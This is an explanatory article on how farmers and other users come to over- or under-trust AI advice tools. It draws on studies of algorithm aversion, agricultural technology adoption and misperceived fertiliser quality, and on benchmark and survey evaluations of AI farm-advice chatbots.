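A user who gives up on a tool stops learning about it. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in a 2001 paper, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

In an example with invented numbers, a farmer knows that the local pesticide dealer is wrong 10% of the time, and tries an app that is wrong only 5% of the time. The farmer notices every error and drops the app as soon as its record looks worse than the dealer's. A single error in the first nine answers is enough, because one in nine is 11%. That happens to 37% of farmers, who then go back to the dealer, even though the dealer is wrong twice as often.

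Now suppose the app is wrong 20% of the time. About 13% of farmers get nine good answers in a row and keep using it, but most of them soon see enough errors to realise it is less accurate than it seemed. Farmers who quit because their first impression was too bad never get that kind of correction. Continued use also doesn't correct an overly good impression when errors are hard to spot. A farmer who recognises only a fifth of the errors sees a 4% error rate and has no reason to stop using the app.

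Wulff and colleagues distinguish experiments in which people see only the result of the option they chose from those in which they also see the result of the option they turned down. A farmer who has gone back to the dealer can easily get some of this extra information by still asking the app questions, without acting on the answers, and later comparing them with what happened.

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion. Their participants chose whether to tie a payment to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

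Later findings are mixed. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect they called algorithm appreciation. The two results are compatible, since Logg's participants had generally not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Experiments by Jones and colleagues fit both patterns. People trusted the AI more than a human at first, but a mixed record instead of a perfect one lowered the AI's success from 90% to 55%, while a human's fell only from 51% to 45%.

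*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a much milder reaction to errors. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

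Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and didn't mind risk, would have bid up to 45 cents for the best tool, 35 for the middle one and 25 for the worst. By that measure, participants bid too little for the best tool and nearly the right amount for the worst, and five times as many errors lowered their bids by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on participants' own instructions to the tool. No group saw zero errors, so the experiment can't show how much the first error matters. It also didn't compare the tool with a human adviser. Errors on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones.

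### Learning to read a tool's confidence

Some tools give a confidence level with each answer. Users could then trust the tool selectively, if they learn how well its confidence predicts accuracy. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this. The 200 online participants were told that an AI was judging which colour of dots was most common in a short animation. They saw its answer and confidence level, guessed whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The colours were actually equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

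Each participant faced one of four AIs, all of which were right half the time. One was roughly honest about its confidence, one was overconfident and one underconfident. The fourth was reversed, so that it was more often right when it reported low confidence. Accuracy rose between the first ten and the last ten of the 50 trials:

| AI's stated confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
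| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct well for an overconfident AI, accepting 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the participants who saw it never learned to use it.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%. In the model,

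log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

where b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how much weight the person gives to its stated confidence. After each answer, the person compares the result with what they expected and adjusts b and w, by more when the surprise is greater. Participants started with b at about 0.6, so they took an answer given with 50% confidence to be right 65% of the time. This is the same generous start that Jones and colleagues found. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, and people expected such an answer to be right only 13% of the time.

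These conditions were close to ideal for learning. Feedback was instant and certain, and the confidence scores were so informative that a perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time. There were also about 25 errors in 50 trials. A clinician whose tool is wrong 5% of the time, and who notices a fifth of its errors, would need 2,500 uses to notice 25, or nearly seven years at one question a day. Many chatbots give no confidence score, and their wrong answers can sound as sure as their right ones.

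### When people trust too much and when too little

How much people trust AI advice depends a lot on whether they already have an opinion when they see it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who were unsure of an answer accepted almost anything the AI told them. Spillner and colleagues had participants commit to an answer first, and found that trusting the AI too little was the more common mistake. When the AI contradicted them, participants rejected its correct predictions about half the time and accepted its wrong ones about a third of the time. The longer they had spent on their own answer, the less willing they were to change it. So a farmer asking how to spray an unfamiliar crop is at risk of trusting the AI too much, while a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis is at risk of trusting it too little.

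Experts also seem more likely to discount good AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. With no AI suggestion, the two groups did about equally well on the questions where the AI would have been right. In three of the four conditions with AI suggestions, the tutors made significantly more errors on those questions than the public did. Logg and colleagues also found that professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

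Feedback matters as much as expertise. Without it, users' trust stays near its starting level, which for current chatbots seems to be high. Users who get feedback can learn quickly, but an early error can make them stop using a tool permanently if they have an alternative. Even users with perfect feedback trust a tool too much when its failures are rare disasters, because most of them won't have experienced one yet.

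The same person can trust an app too little on one question and too much on another. A farmer might stop asking about weeds after one spray visibly fails, even though the app's herbicide advice is usually good, but keep following its sowing dates, which are wrong more often. The farmer becomes wary of advice whose next error would have been easy to spot anyway, and has no reason to suspect the sowing dates because their errors stay hidden.

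## Why do experienced farmers still misjudge new technologies?

Most people in the experiments on AI advice spent only minutes with their adviser and had little to lose. Farmers who try a new seed or fertiliser live with the results for years, so they have good reason to judge it carefully. In decades of studies by agricultural economists, some groups of farmers learned quickly how to use a new product, while others still got a basic choice wrong after 18 years of growing the same crop.

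### Learning by doing and from neighbours

During the Green Revolution, Indian farmers gained access to high-yielding seeds that had to be managed differently from the ones they knew. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, analysed surveys that followed a nationally representative sample of rural households as these seeds spread. Many farmers held back because they didn't know how to manage the new seeds, though this mattered less with experience. The seeds also became more profitable as farmers and their neighbours grew more of them.

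Economists describe this kind of learning with the target-input model. In its simplest form,

profit = k − (θ − x)²

where x is the amount of an input such as fertiliser, θ is the right amount for that land, and k is the profit at the right amount. The farmer doesn't know θ, but each harvest gives a rough estimate of it. Suppose the estimate from one harvest is typically off by 20 kilograms. The average of n estimates is then typically off by 20/√n. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, the expected loss is 400/n, so it falls by three quarters between the first harvest and the fourth. A neighbour's harvest on similar land increases n just as the farmer's own does.

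Farmers can learn from a neighbour's trial without paying for their own, which gives them a reason to wait. *Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption?*, a later article on hybrid rice in the Indian state of Bihar, notes that Foster and Rosenzweig also found that farmers with richer neighbours were more likely to put off planting the new seeds and watch the neighbours' expensive experiments first.

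In southern Ghana in the 1990s, farmers who had long grown maize and cassava were switching to pineapples for export to Europe. Pineapples respond strongly to fertiliser, but the farmers disagreed about how much to use. In *Learning About a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2008) traced how the farmers worked this out. Interviewers visited 180 households in three villages every six weeks for two years and recorded inputs and profits for each plot. They also read each farmer the names of seven random villagers and asked whether the farmer had ever gone to them for advice. The median farmer had two such contacts.

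Conley and Udry then classed each harvest as good or bad news, depending on whether it earned more or less than was typical for nearby plots with similar fertiliser at about the same time. They had 107 cases, from 47 farmers, in which someone planted again after seeing such results. Farmers who had seen more bad news about their own fertiliser level were much more likely to change it. An increase of one standard deviation in bad news raised the chance that a farmer would start or stop using fertiliser from 13% to about 72%. When a contact did surprisingly well, farmers moved toward the contact's amount, whether it was higher or lower than their own.

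Only newcomers to pineapple copied in this way. Farmers who had grown it since before 1994 did not react to good news, presumably because they already had firm views. The newcomers copied selectively, following experienced growers and people about as wealthy as themselves. As a check, Conley and Udry ran the same analysis on maize and cassava, which everyone already knew how to grow, and found no copying between contacts. When they counted everyone living nearby as a contact, maize growers did seem to copy one another, but only because neighbouring fields share rain and pests.

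Some newcomers learned the wrong lesson from one or two lucky harvests. About a quarter of the farmers moved toward what Conley and Udry believed was the right level of fertiliser, and their profits grew by an average of 122 cedis per plant. A similar number cut their fertiliser after seeing somebody do unexpectedly well with little, and their profits grew by only 62. The right level is partly the researchers' judgement, but official advice was more than ten times the average amount in use. The mistake doesn't seem to have lasted, since nearly all pineapple growers in the villages were using fertiliser when the researchers returned several years later.

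An AI app's users can share experience in the same way, but each report is less useful. A pineapple grower could copy a neighbour's dose exactly, using the same product on similar soil. A farmer who hears that an app correctly identified a neighbour's armyworm will ask about a different problem, or describe the same one differently, and get a different answer. The neighbour's story is therefore evidence of how often the app is right, but only weak evidence about its next answer. θ is also fixed in the model, whereas a vendor can replace the system behind an app at any time.

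Knowledge of how to use the tool carries over best, and this is mostly what Foster and Rosenzweig's farmers were learning about their seeds. App users can learn by trial that they get better answers when they name the crop, its growth stage and the spraying method, and they can pass this on. This knowledge has limits, though, since the app still recommended fomesafen to Wu after he mentioned both his sesame and his drone.

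### Variables that farmers don't notice

Seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, had an average of 18 years' experience when Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein studied them for *Learning Through Noticing* (2014). The farmers cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest about five weeks later. A typical farmer had probably harvested well over 100 crops by then.

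The researchers asked 489 farmers about their own methods. Only 1% couldn't give the distance between their lines, but 86% couldn't state the size of their pods, and 87% would not guess the best size.

The researchers then ran trials with 117 of these farmers on the farmers' own plots. In one group, farmers cut pods as usual and staff sorted them into small, medium and large. In the other, staff chose the pod weights, which covered a wider range. Each trial had about 300 pods, and the farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and recording.

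Moving from their average pod size to the best one would have raised the median farmer's income by 7% in the first group and 38% in the second. Nobody measured later incomes, so these figures are projections from the trial harvests and assume steady prices. The farmers did much better on the distance between pods, which they did keep track of. Most already used 15 centimetres, which was the better of the two distances tested for 80% of them.

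Seeing the trial did not measurably change the size of the pods farmers cut afterwards. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of results from the farmer's own plot, showing which pod size had earned the most, and talked it through. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing their methods had risen by 16 percentage points relative to a control group, in which about 11% did. Pods had averaged 106 grams at the start, and these farmers' pods were now about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's.

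The 7 grams is weak evidence by itself. It was significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level in a stricter version of the analysis. But the change in pod size after the table was clearly larger than the change after the trial alone (p = 0.003, or 0.015 in the stricter version). The average also understates the response, because the table advised some farmers to cut larger pods and others smaller ones. However, farmers knew a summary was coming, so they had less reason to study the raw results themselves.

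Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model of limited attention. A farmer makes dozens of choices that might affect the harvest and can't track them all, so he tracks only those he thinks are likely to matter. He makes the others more or less at random, which amounts to running an experiment every season, but he doesn't remember what he did and so can't connect it to the harvest. If he wrongly believes that pod size is unimportant, he never sees the evidence against that belief, however many crops he grows. The resulting loss can far outweigh the effort of tracking the choice.

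The risk of missing something grows with the number of choices. Suppose each of N choices matters with probability p, and the farmer considers any given choice important with probability q. The chance that he overlooks at least one choice that matters is

1 − (pq + 1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, the chance is about 27% for 5 choices and 71% for 20.

Experience can even steer attention to the wrong things. Hanna and colleagues retell the story of farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. In cold weather the farmers put blankets over the hoods, as if the tractors needed the same protection as bullocks, even though this can make an engine overheat. They also didn't clean the air filters or change the oil filters, which bullocks don't have. Users of AI tools may make a similar mistake if they judge a chatbot as they would a person. A person who gives a fluent,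 detailed answer usually knows the subject, but a chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

The same problem seems to affect managers. In an experiment with Indian textile mills, free consulting raised productivity by 17%, although much of the advice was to use information the mills could already collect, such as defects for each design. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the managers could have found the patterns in this information themselves if they had known where to look. The consultants also brought outside knowledge and helped the mills apply it, so closer attention to the information may explain only part of the gain.

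People who use an AI tool also have many things to track. Its accuracy might depend on how common the crop is, how long the conversation has run, or whether one question combines several tasks, as Wu's did when he asked how to kill weeds and insects at the same time. A farmer who sorts answers only into "pests" and "fertiliser" could use the app for years without learning whether combined questions produce more errors. The model implies a simple test, which is to ask users how many of last month's questions were of a certain type. If they have no idea, more experience probably won't teach them whether that type is risky.

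One advantage of AI tools is that the chat record preserves every question word for word. A seaweed farmer weighs the harvest, but by then can no longer measure the original pod size. The chat record usually doesn't show what happened in the field, but a vendor or cooperative that collected outcomes from its users could give each of them a table like the one the seaweed farmers received.

### When one change requires another

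The seaweed trials tested only pod size and spacing. New technologies often require several changes at once, which can make a good one look bad at first. Suppose a farmer earns 100 with traditional seed and no fertiliser. With improved seed alone, the farmer earns 80, because the seed costs more and does poorly in unfertilised soil. With fertiliser alone, the farmer earns 90. A careful farmer who tests one change at a time will reject both, even though using them together would earn 150.

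Laajaj and Macours (2024), in *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture*, studied this problem in Siaya, western Kenya. In 48 randomly chosen villages, they invited farmers to host trials on their own land for three seasons. Each trial compared five combinations of modern inputs with a control plot. The researchers followed these farmers and others in 48 villages without trials for six seasons.

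The trials showed clear yield gains, and farmers used more and more of the tested inputs on the rest of their land. But their profits did not rise at first, and may have fallen. Some of their old habits did not suit the new inputs. For example, the best number of seeds per hole depends on whether the seed is an improved variety. Farmers discovered some of the right combinations over time, but also made new mistakes. The effect on profits improved gradually, and was positive for less skilled farmers by the last season.

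The more skilled farmers learned faster, experimented more, and made more of the new mistakes. Less skilled farmers tended to adopt the inputs one or two seasons later, and they knew more about what the skilled farmers were using than about each other's choices. Foster and Rosenzweig saw similar waiting in India, except that here the early adopters differed in skill rather than wealth.

Anyone who judges a package by its first season could give up too early. A farmer who can afford only half of an app's plan could conclude that the app gives bad advice, even if the full plan would have worked. On the other hand, an app can recommend a combination of changes that a farmer making one change at a time might never find. When a combination fails, though, it is harder to learn why. Wu sprayed four chemicals together and could not tell from the dead plants alone which one was to blame.

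### Blaming the product for the weather

Many Tanzanian farmers suspect that their local fertiliser is fake or diluted. In *Misperceived quality*, Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2021) sampled fertiliser from sellers in an important farming region and found that it met industry standards. The farmers' suspicions still lowered the price they were willing to pay.

In the master's thesis *Ambiguity and Credence Quality*, Norton (2020) measured the effect with 348 maize farmers in the same region. On average, they thought only 66% of the fertiliser in their local market was good. In earlier tests, all but two of about 300 samples of urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, had met the standard. Norton then asked the farmers to bid for bags of urea with different labels. They offered 46% more for a bag described as laboratory-tested than for one described as local, although all the bags held the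 same tested product. Farmers who believed all their local fertiliser was good offered almost no premium.

*Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) uses a learning model to show how a false belief about a credence good such as fertiliser can survive many seasons. Good and bad fertiliser produce overlapping ranges of harvests, so a farmer can mistake bad luck or bad management for a bad product.

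Suppose that 1% of bags are bad. With a good bag, the harvest is poor 30% of the time because of drought, pests or late planting, and with a bad bag it is poor 80% of the time. Over 1,000 harvests, this gives:

| | Poor harvests | Other harvests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fertiliser | 297 | 693 | 990 |
| Bad fertiliser | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

A farmer who blames every poor harvest on the fertiliser will think about 30% of bags are bad, close to the 34% that Norton's farmers suspected. The fertiliser was actually good in 297 of the 305 cases, but more seasons will only make the farmer more confident in the wrong estimate.

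In Norton's version of the model, the farmer also ignores ordinary harvests and counts only very good ones as proof of good fertiliser. If 400 of the 695 other harvests are that good, the estimate rises to 305 out of 705, or 43%.

A farmer who knew exactly how often harvests fail with good fertiliser and with bad could eventually work out the truth. If 34% of bags were bad, 47% of harvests would be poor instead of 30.5%. But the farmer would need about 65 harvests to tell these two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

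The evidence that farmers wrongly distrust fertiliser is stronger than the evidence for how they came to distrust it. Norton held focus groups in four villages and interviewed people in the trade. An official at Tanzania's fertiliser regulator described tobacco growers who blamed a blended fertiliser for yellow, stunted plants, but the official tested it and found it was pure. Norton also found that Ugandan farmers in areas with more variable rainfall were more suspicious of fertiliser, but the statistical model explained only about 2% of the differences in their beliefs. Only a third of the Tanzanian sample had ever bought fertiliser, so many of them must have formed their opinion from other people's stories. *Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) describes a later trial in which purchases rose after the researchers told farmers and sellers the test results.

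Noise in harvests can also keep a bad product on the market. Norton cites research which argued that this happened with poor fertiliser in Uganda because farmers couldn't detect it in their harvests, although a later survey found no nutrients missing from the fertiliser.

Whether people overrate or underrate an AI tool depends on how often things go wrong regardless of its advice. Suppose a farming app gives bad advice 5% of the time, but 30% of harvests are poor for other reasons. A farmer who grades the advice by the harvest will think the app is wrong at least 30% of the time. Now suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about minor infections, 95% of which clear up under any treatment. The chatbot could be wrong a fifth of the time and still seem right in 95% of cases. Even if both remember every case perfectly, the farmer will trust a good tool too little and the doctor will trust a mediocre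 one too much.

Norton gives a medical example from Tanzania, where clinics sometimes diagnosed malaria in patients who did not have it. Whether those patients recovered after taking malaria drugs was no evidence of how well the drugs worked, so their communities learned about the drugs more slowly. An AI tool's diagnosis creates the same problem if nobody confirms it with a test.

An app's written answer is easier to inspect than a bag of fertiliser. A farmer can't see how much nitrogen a bag contains, but can compare a recommended herbicide with the product label or ask an agronomist before spraying. However, testing 300 of the app's answers reveals much less about how it will handle a new kind of question, or how it will perform after its next update, than testing a sample of bags reveals about the rest of the shipment.

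### One year's results

Even a farmer who notices everything and assigns blame fairly can misjudge a technology by using it in an unusual year. In *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2020) measured how much investment returns vary, using surveys that followed the same people for several years. In India and Ghana, the return on what farmers spent at planting time depended heavily on the rain that followed. Changes in crop prices affected it about as much.

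Researchers who estimate such returns usually have data from one year. Using long rainfall records, Rosenzweig and Udry calculated that in both countries, a single-year estimate had only a 5% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the average return over many years. These estimates came from whole surveys, so a farmer with one season has even less evidence.

Asking more neighbours in the same year doesn't solve this, because they all had similar weather. Suppose the return differs from year to year with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and from farm to farm within a year with one of 60 points. The typical error of an average over m years and n farms per year is

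√(30²/m + 60²/(m × n))

For one farm in one year, this gives 67 points. A hundred farms in one year reduce it to 31 points, and it can never fall below 30 however many farms join. One farm followed for ten years gets it down to 21. (This assumes that the farm is typical and that its good and bad luck doesn't carry over from year to year.)

Comparing places with different rainfall in the same year is not a reliable substitute for following the same farmers over time. Using rainfall data for 75 villages in Ghana, Rosenzweig and Udry found that the two methods gave different results. One likely reason is that farmers in wetter areas were wealthier to begin with.

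Small firms face similar swings. In Sri Lanka, the profits of small businesses varied over time with a standard deviation of about half their average, partly with the seasons. Suppose the owner of such a business follows a chatbot's advice on pricing and it raises profits by 10%. With the method used earlier to compare two tools, the number of quarters needed both before and after the change is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.1)² = 392

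That is 98 years of data on each side. Some of the variation is seasonal, so comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would help, but the owner would still need far more data than any firm has.

Health research has the same problem. Rosenzweig and Udry cite a reanalysis of a well-known deworming study, which found that the study's estimated benefits could be up to twice those of a typical year. Worm infections vary with rainfall, and they were unusually heavy during the study.

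Year-to-year variation also makes it harder to judge whether an app's advice was wrong. If the app recommends more fertiliser at planting and a drought follows, the farmer loses money, but the advice may still have been right on average. Unlike a bag of seed, though, an app could have taken the weather forecast into account, so if it ignored a reliable forecast of drought, its advice was faulty. The farmer can't easily tell which happened without knowing what information the app used.

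The usual remedy for year-to-year variation is to average results over many years. This works reasonably well for a seed variety that stays the same for a decade, but much less well for AI tools, because vendors can update them several times a year. By the time a farmer has seen an app's advice through wet years, dry years and price slumps, that advice will have come from many different versions of the app, and the current version may have been through only one harvest.

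## How accurate is AI farm advice, and can farmers tell?

Harvests depend on much besides advice, so researchers usually judge an AI tool's answers by comparing them with what an expert or an official guide recommends. This takes days instead of seasons, and it can catch errors that a farmer would never notice in the field.

### What extension scientists found

Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes a test of eight AI models on ten questions about growing cucumbers, covering diseases, pesticides, nutrients and general practice. Leah Fronk, an extension educator who ran the test with Jim Ladlee, rated the answers for accuracy and usefulness against what she would recommend from the service's research-based guides. The free version of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok 3 did relatively well. Others gave incomplete or unclear answers, and some of the advice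 could have done harm under local conditions.

Fruit Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026) reports that paid versions generally beat free ones, though Gemini was an exception. Fronk and Ladlee thought the tools were useful for identifying pests and diseases from photographs but not reliable enough for choosing a pesticide or its rate.

The test was informal, with one grader and no published scores. Its ten questions could reveal bad answers but were too few to show that a tool is reliable. Penn State also has an interest in the result, since the same article recommends Tilva, an AI tool the service launched in January 2026. Some of the models were already old, including Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

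*Battle of the Bots*, an undated test by the weed-management network GROW, also covers older chatbots. Its scores are mostly of historical interest, but the mistakes are still informative. Four extension weed scientists graded four chatbots on 24 questions, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The best, ChatGPT, earned 60% of the available points. All four did worst on questions about herbicide labels, where even ExtensionBot, which draws on extension publications, got only 43%.

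The chatbots' answers about labels were often incomplete rather than false. When asked whether clethodim, a grass killer, can be used in alfalfa, all four correctly said yes. But they left out that some grasses survive it and that mixing it with certain other products can weaken it, and a farmer could not tell from the answer that anything was missing.

### Larger tests

Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026), in *KrishokChat*, built a much bigger test in Bengali from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh. For questions about treatments, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the source on the chemical, the dose and the unit. The models answered about 350 of these questions twice, first from memory and then with the relevant official text in front of them. This table gives the results for four of the six models:

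| Model | Correct, from memory | Correct, with official text | Unsupported chemical, from memory | Unsupported chemical, with official text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5-FL | 44% | 52% | 16% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39% | 54% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 50% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 2% | 5% |

An unsupported chemical is one the official source did not recommend for that problem. Most other incorrect answers left something out. Llama looks safest when answering from memory, probably because it seldom recommended any chemical.

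The scoring is strict, so these are not the error rates a farmer would experience. An answer with a slightly different dose fails, and an unsupported chemical might still work in the field. But naming another chemical in one answer out of 20, even when the model has the right page, is a real problem for an app that people use to decide what to spray. *KrishokChat* also includes questions that farmers had asked in interviews and online, and the scoring flagged invented content in 38% of Gemini's answers to 350 of them.

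Some developers add a safety check. The Ghanaian system in *Pezego-HITL* (2026) compares each draft answer with a list of registered pesticide ingredients and with the crop's growth stage, then passes it to an agronomist. The agronomist matters because a check of registration alone could have approved the fomesafen that killed Wu's sesame.

Digital Green, the non-profit behind the FarmerChat app, has tested models on questions from farmers in Bihar, India. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, broke expert answers into single facts, such as the size and date of the first urea dose, and counted how many of them a model's answer contained. An expert answer had about nine facts. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, included 26% of them, or two to three. After training on about 12,000 expert answers, it included 50%, but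 the share of its own statements that matched an expert fact fell from 64% to 53%. An unmatched statement may still be correct, since the expert may have left it out.

Singh and colleagues also checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for contradictions with the experts. They found about six from the untrained models and three from the trained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doses more than double the recommended amount appeared at most twice, but two cases in 200 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

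Results also varied by topic. The trained model's combined score for completeness and accuracy was 61% on irrigation, 56% on pests and 45% on harvest timing. Its score on when to harvest vegetables was only 23%, but that figure could be far off because each pairing of crop and topic had about 11 questions. Singh and colleagues suggest that irrigation has standard recommendations, while the best harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

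Models do better on general agronomy. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026) introduces AI AgriBench, a set of 416 questions and answers drawn from American extension publications. More than 20 agronomy professionals checked and edited the answers, and three language models score each tool against them. The project's director, Vikram Adve, says the best models understand core agronomy deeply, but answering real farmers' questions takes more than that. *AgriEval* (2025) tested 51 models on Chinese agriculture questions in an exam format and found that even the strongest struggled with questions about managing production.

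AI AgriBench keeps its questions confidential so that vendors cannot tune their tools to them, but vendors who want a score receive the questions, run them on their own systems and send in the answers. Bayer, John Deere and Digital Green belong to the consortium behind the test, so some of the organizations that set its direction also have products to sell.

The strongest models at the end of 2026 would presumably beat most of the scores above, but farmers won't necessarily get the benefit. A free app has to be cheap to run, and Singh and colleagues recommend a small trained model partly because it costs 85% less than GPT-4.

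### What farmers say

For *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, the survey company 60 Decibels, in partnership with Digital Green, interviewed 450 Kenyan farmers who use FarmerChat. Of these, 99% called its recommendations trustworthy, and 87% said they had no good alternative. One in ten reported a problem, mostly a technical one such as slow performance or poor image recognition, and some found the answers too long or complex. Users can notice most of these faults without knowing any agronomy.

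To check whether farmers also followed the advice, the interviewers took each farmer's last three questions from the app's logs, read out only the topic of each, and asked what the farmer had done about it. Two thirds had acted on an answer. Of those, 80% described something that at least partly matched the app's recommendation, so about 53% of all the farmers showed that they had followed it at least in part.

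*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 800 users of five AI services in Kenya and Bihar, including FarmerChat. The average net promoter score (the percentage of users who would enthusiastically recommend a service minus the percentage who would not) was 60, compared with 46 for digital farming services worldwide. Users who would not recommend a service mostly complained that its information was incomplete or not relevant enough. Among those who had not applied the advice, half said this was because they lacked money or supplies, so not following advice doesn't prove distrust. The sample was unusually well educated, with 30% holding a university, polytechnic or similar qualification.

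The International Food Policy Research Institute and Digital Green are observing how farmers in India and Kenya use FarmerChat. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports, as a preliminary observation, that trust rose markedly when the advice matched farmers' own experience and what other advisers had told them. Comparing advice in this way would expose an app that gives nonsensical answers, but it can also lead farmers to trust an app that repeats an outdated local practice more than one that correctly advises against it.

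Farmers may also value an app for reasons that have little to do with agronomy. IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) reports on what farmers value from digital advice, and its title suggests that they value help with selling more than help with growing. An app that finds a farmer a better buyer could deserve a high rating even if its fertiliser advice is mediocre.

### Why following the advice proves little

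Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) cites a 60 Decibels finding that 70% of farmers applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days, and offers this as evidence that the approach is working. The finding shows that farmers can use the app and take it seriously, which matters because accurate advice is useless if nobody follows it. For this reason, *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, 2026) argues against judging advisory services by accuracy scores alone.

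But the figure would be the same for good and bad advice if farmers couldn't tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 farmers each get one recommendation, and 70% of them follow it. If the app is wrong 5% of the time, 35 farmers follow bad advice. If it is wrong 30% of the time, 210 do, but the survey figure is 70% in both cases. Wu would have counted as a success, since he applied the whole plan within a day.

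Satisfaction ratings have similar problems. Surveys that ask about the past 30 days often reach farmers before the harvest, so the farmers are rating how clear and plausible the answer was. Farmers with no other adviser may also be grateful, perhaps reasonably, for an app that is right only half the time. And farmers who gave up on an app after a bad answer are less likely to be included in a survey of its users.

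The 99% and the test scores aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Kenyan farmers are mistaken. Singh and colleagues tested experimental models on questions from Bihar, whereas the live app looks up passages in extension documents, and Kenya has different crops and pests. An agronomist could check whether the farmers were right by grading the three answers that the interviewers asked about, which Digital Green already has in its logs.

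### No trial has reported harvests yet

No randomised trial seems to have reported yields or incomes from farmers who received AI advice, but at least three are planned or under way:

- *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* is a plan to test FarmerChat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, over two seasons. The outcomes include yields and household income.
- *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages in the Oromia region. The programme started in June 2026 and runs to the end of 2027.
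- *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria and measures yields and profit margins. Every farmer in the study can use the AI tool, so it appears to compare ways of presenting advice rather than AI advice with none.

Researchers have tested simpler phone services much more thoroughly than chatbots. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised rollout of one such service among 13,675 Indian rice farmers. Devex's opinion piece *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* counts more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and reports that yields improved overall. These services sent text messages, voice advice and videos, which staff can check before thousands of people receive them. A chatbot composes a new answer for each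 farmer, so the earlier trials show that phone advice can help, but not that a chatbot's advice is accurate enough to help.

*Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, comes closest to reporting a harvest result. Researchers entered a plot in a farm management competition and let ChatGPT-4o make the decisions for a whole season, using data on soil, weather and past performance. The plot's yield ranked in the top third, among experienced producers. This is encouraging, but a plot run no better than average would finish in the top third one time in three by chance. The researchers also supplied far more data than most farmers type into a phone.

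Even a successful trial would not fully settle how accurate the advice is. If it raises the average yield by 5% but causes one farmer in 500 to lose the entire crop, those losses reduce the average by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### Farmers who prefer a human adviser

German farmers lean the other way. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, surveyed 250 arable farmers in autumn 2024 about fungicide for wheat. Each farmer saw three pairs of advisers, one human and one AI, and said how much more they would pay for one than for the other. The researchers told farmers that each adviser's past recommendations had improved the farmer's economic result 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. The two advisers were supposed to be otherwise identical.

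Most of the farmers in the sample were at least somewhat anxious about AI, and those who were offered to pay more for a human adviser even when the AI had the better record. Interest in using an AI tool was generally low. The results are preliminary, and the choices were hypothetical, so the farmers had no money at stake.

These farmers could hardly have learned the difference from experience. By the formula used earlier to compare two tools, it takes about 430 decisions with each adviser to tell one that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. At three fungicide decisions a year, that is more than 140 years. The survey gave farmers accuracy figures they could never have worked out themselves, and many still gave those figures little weight.

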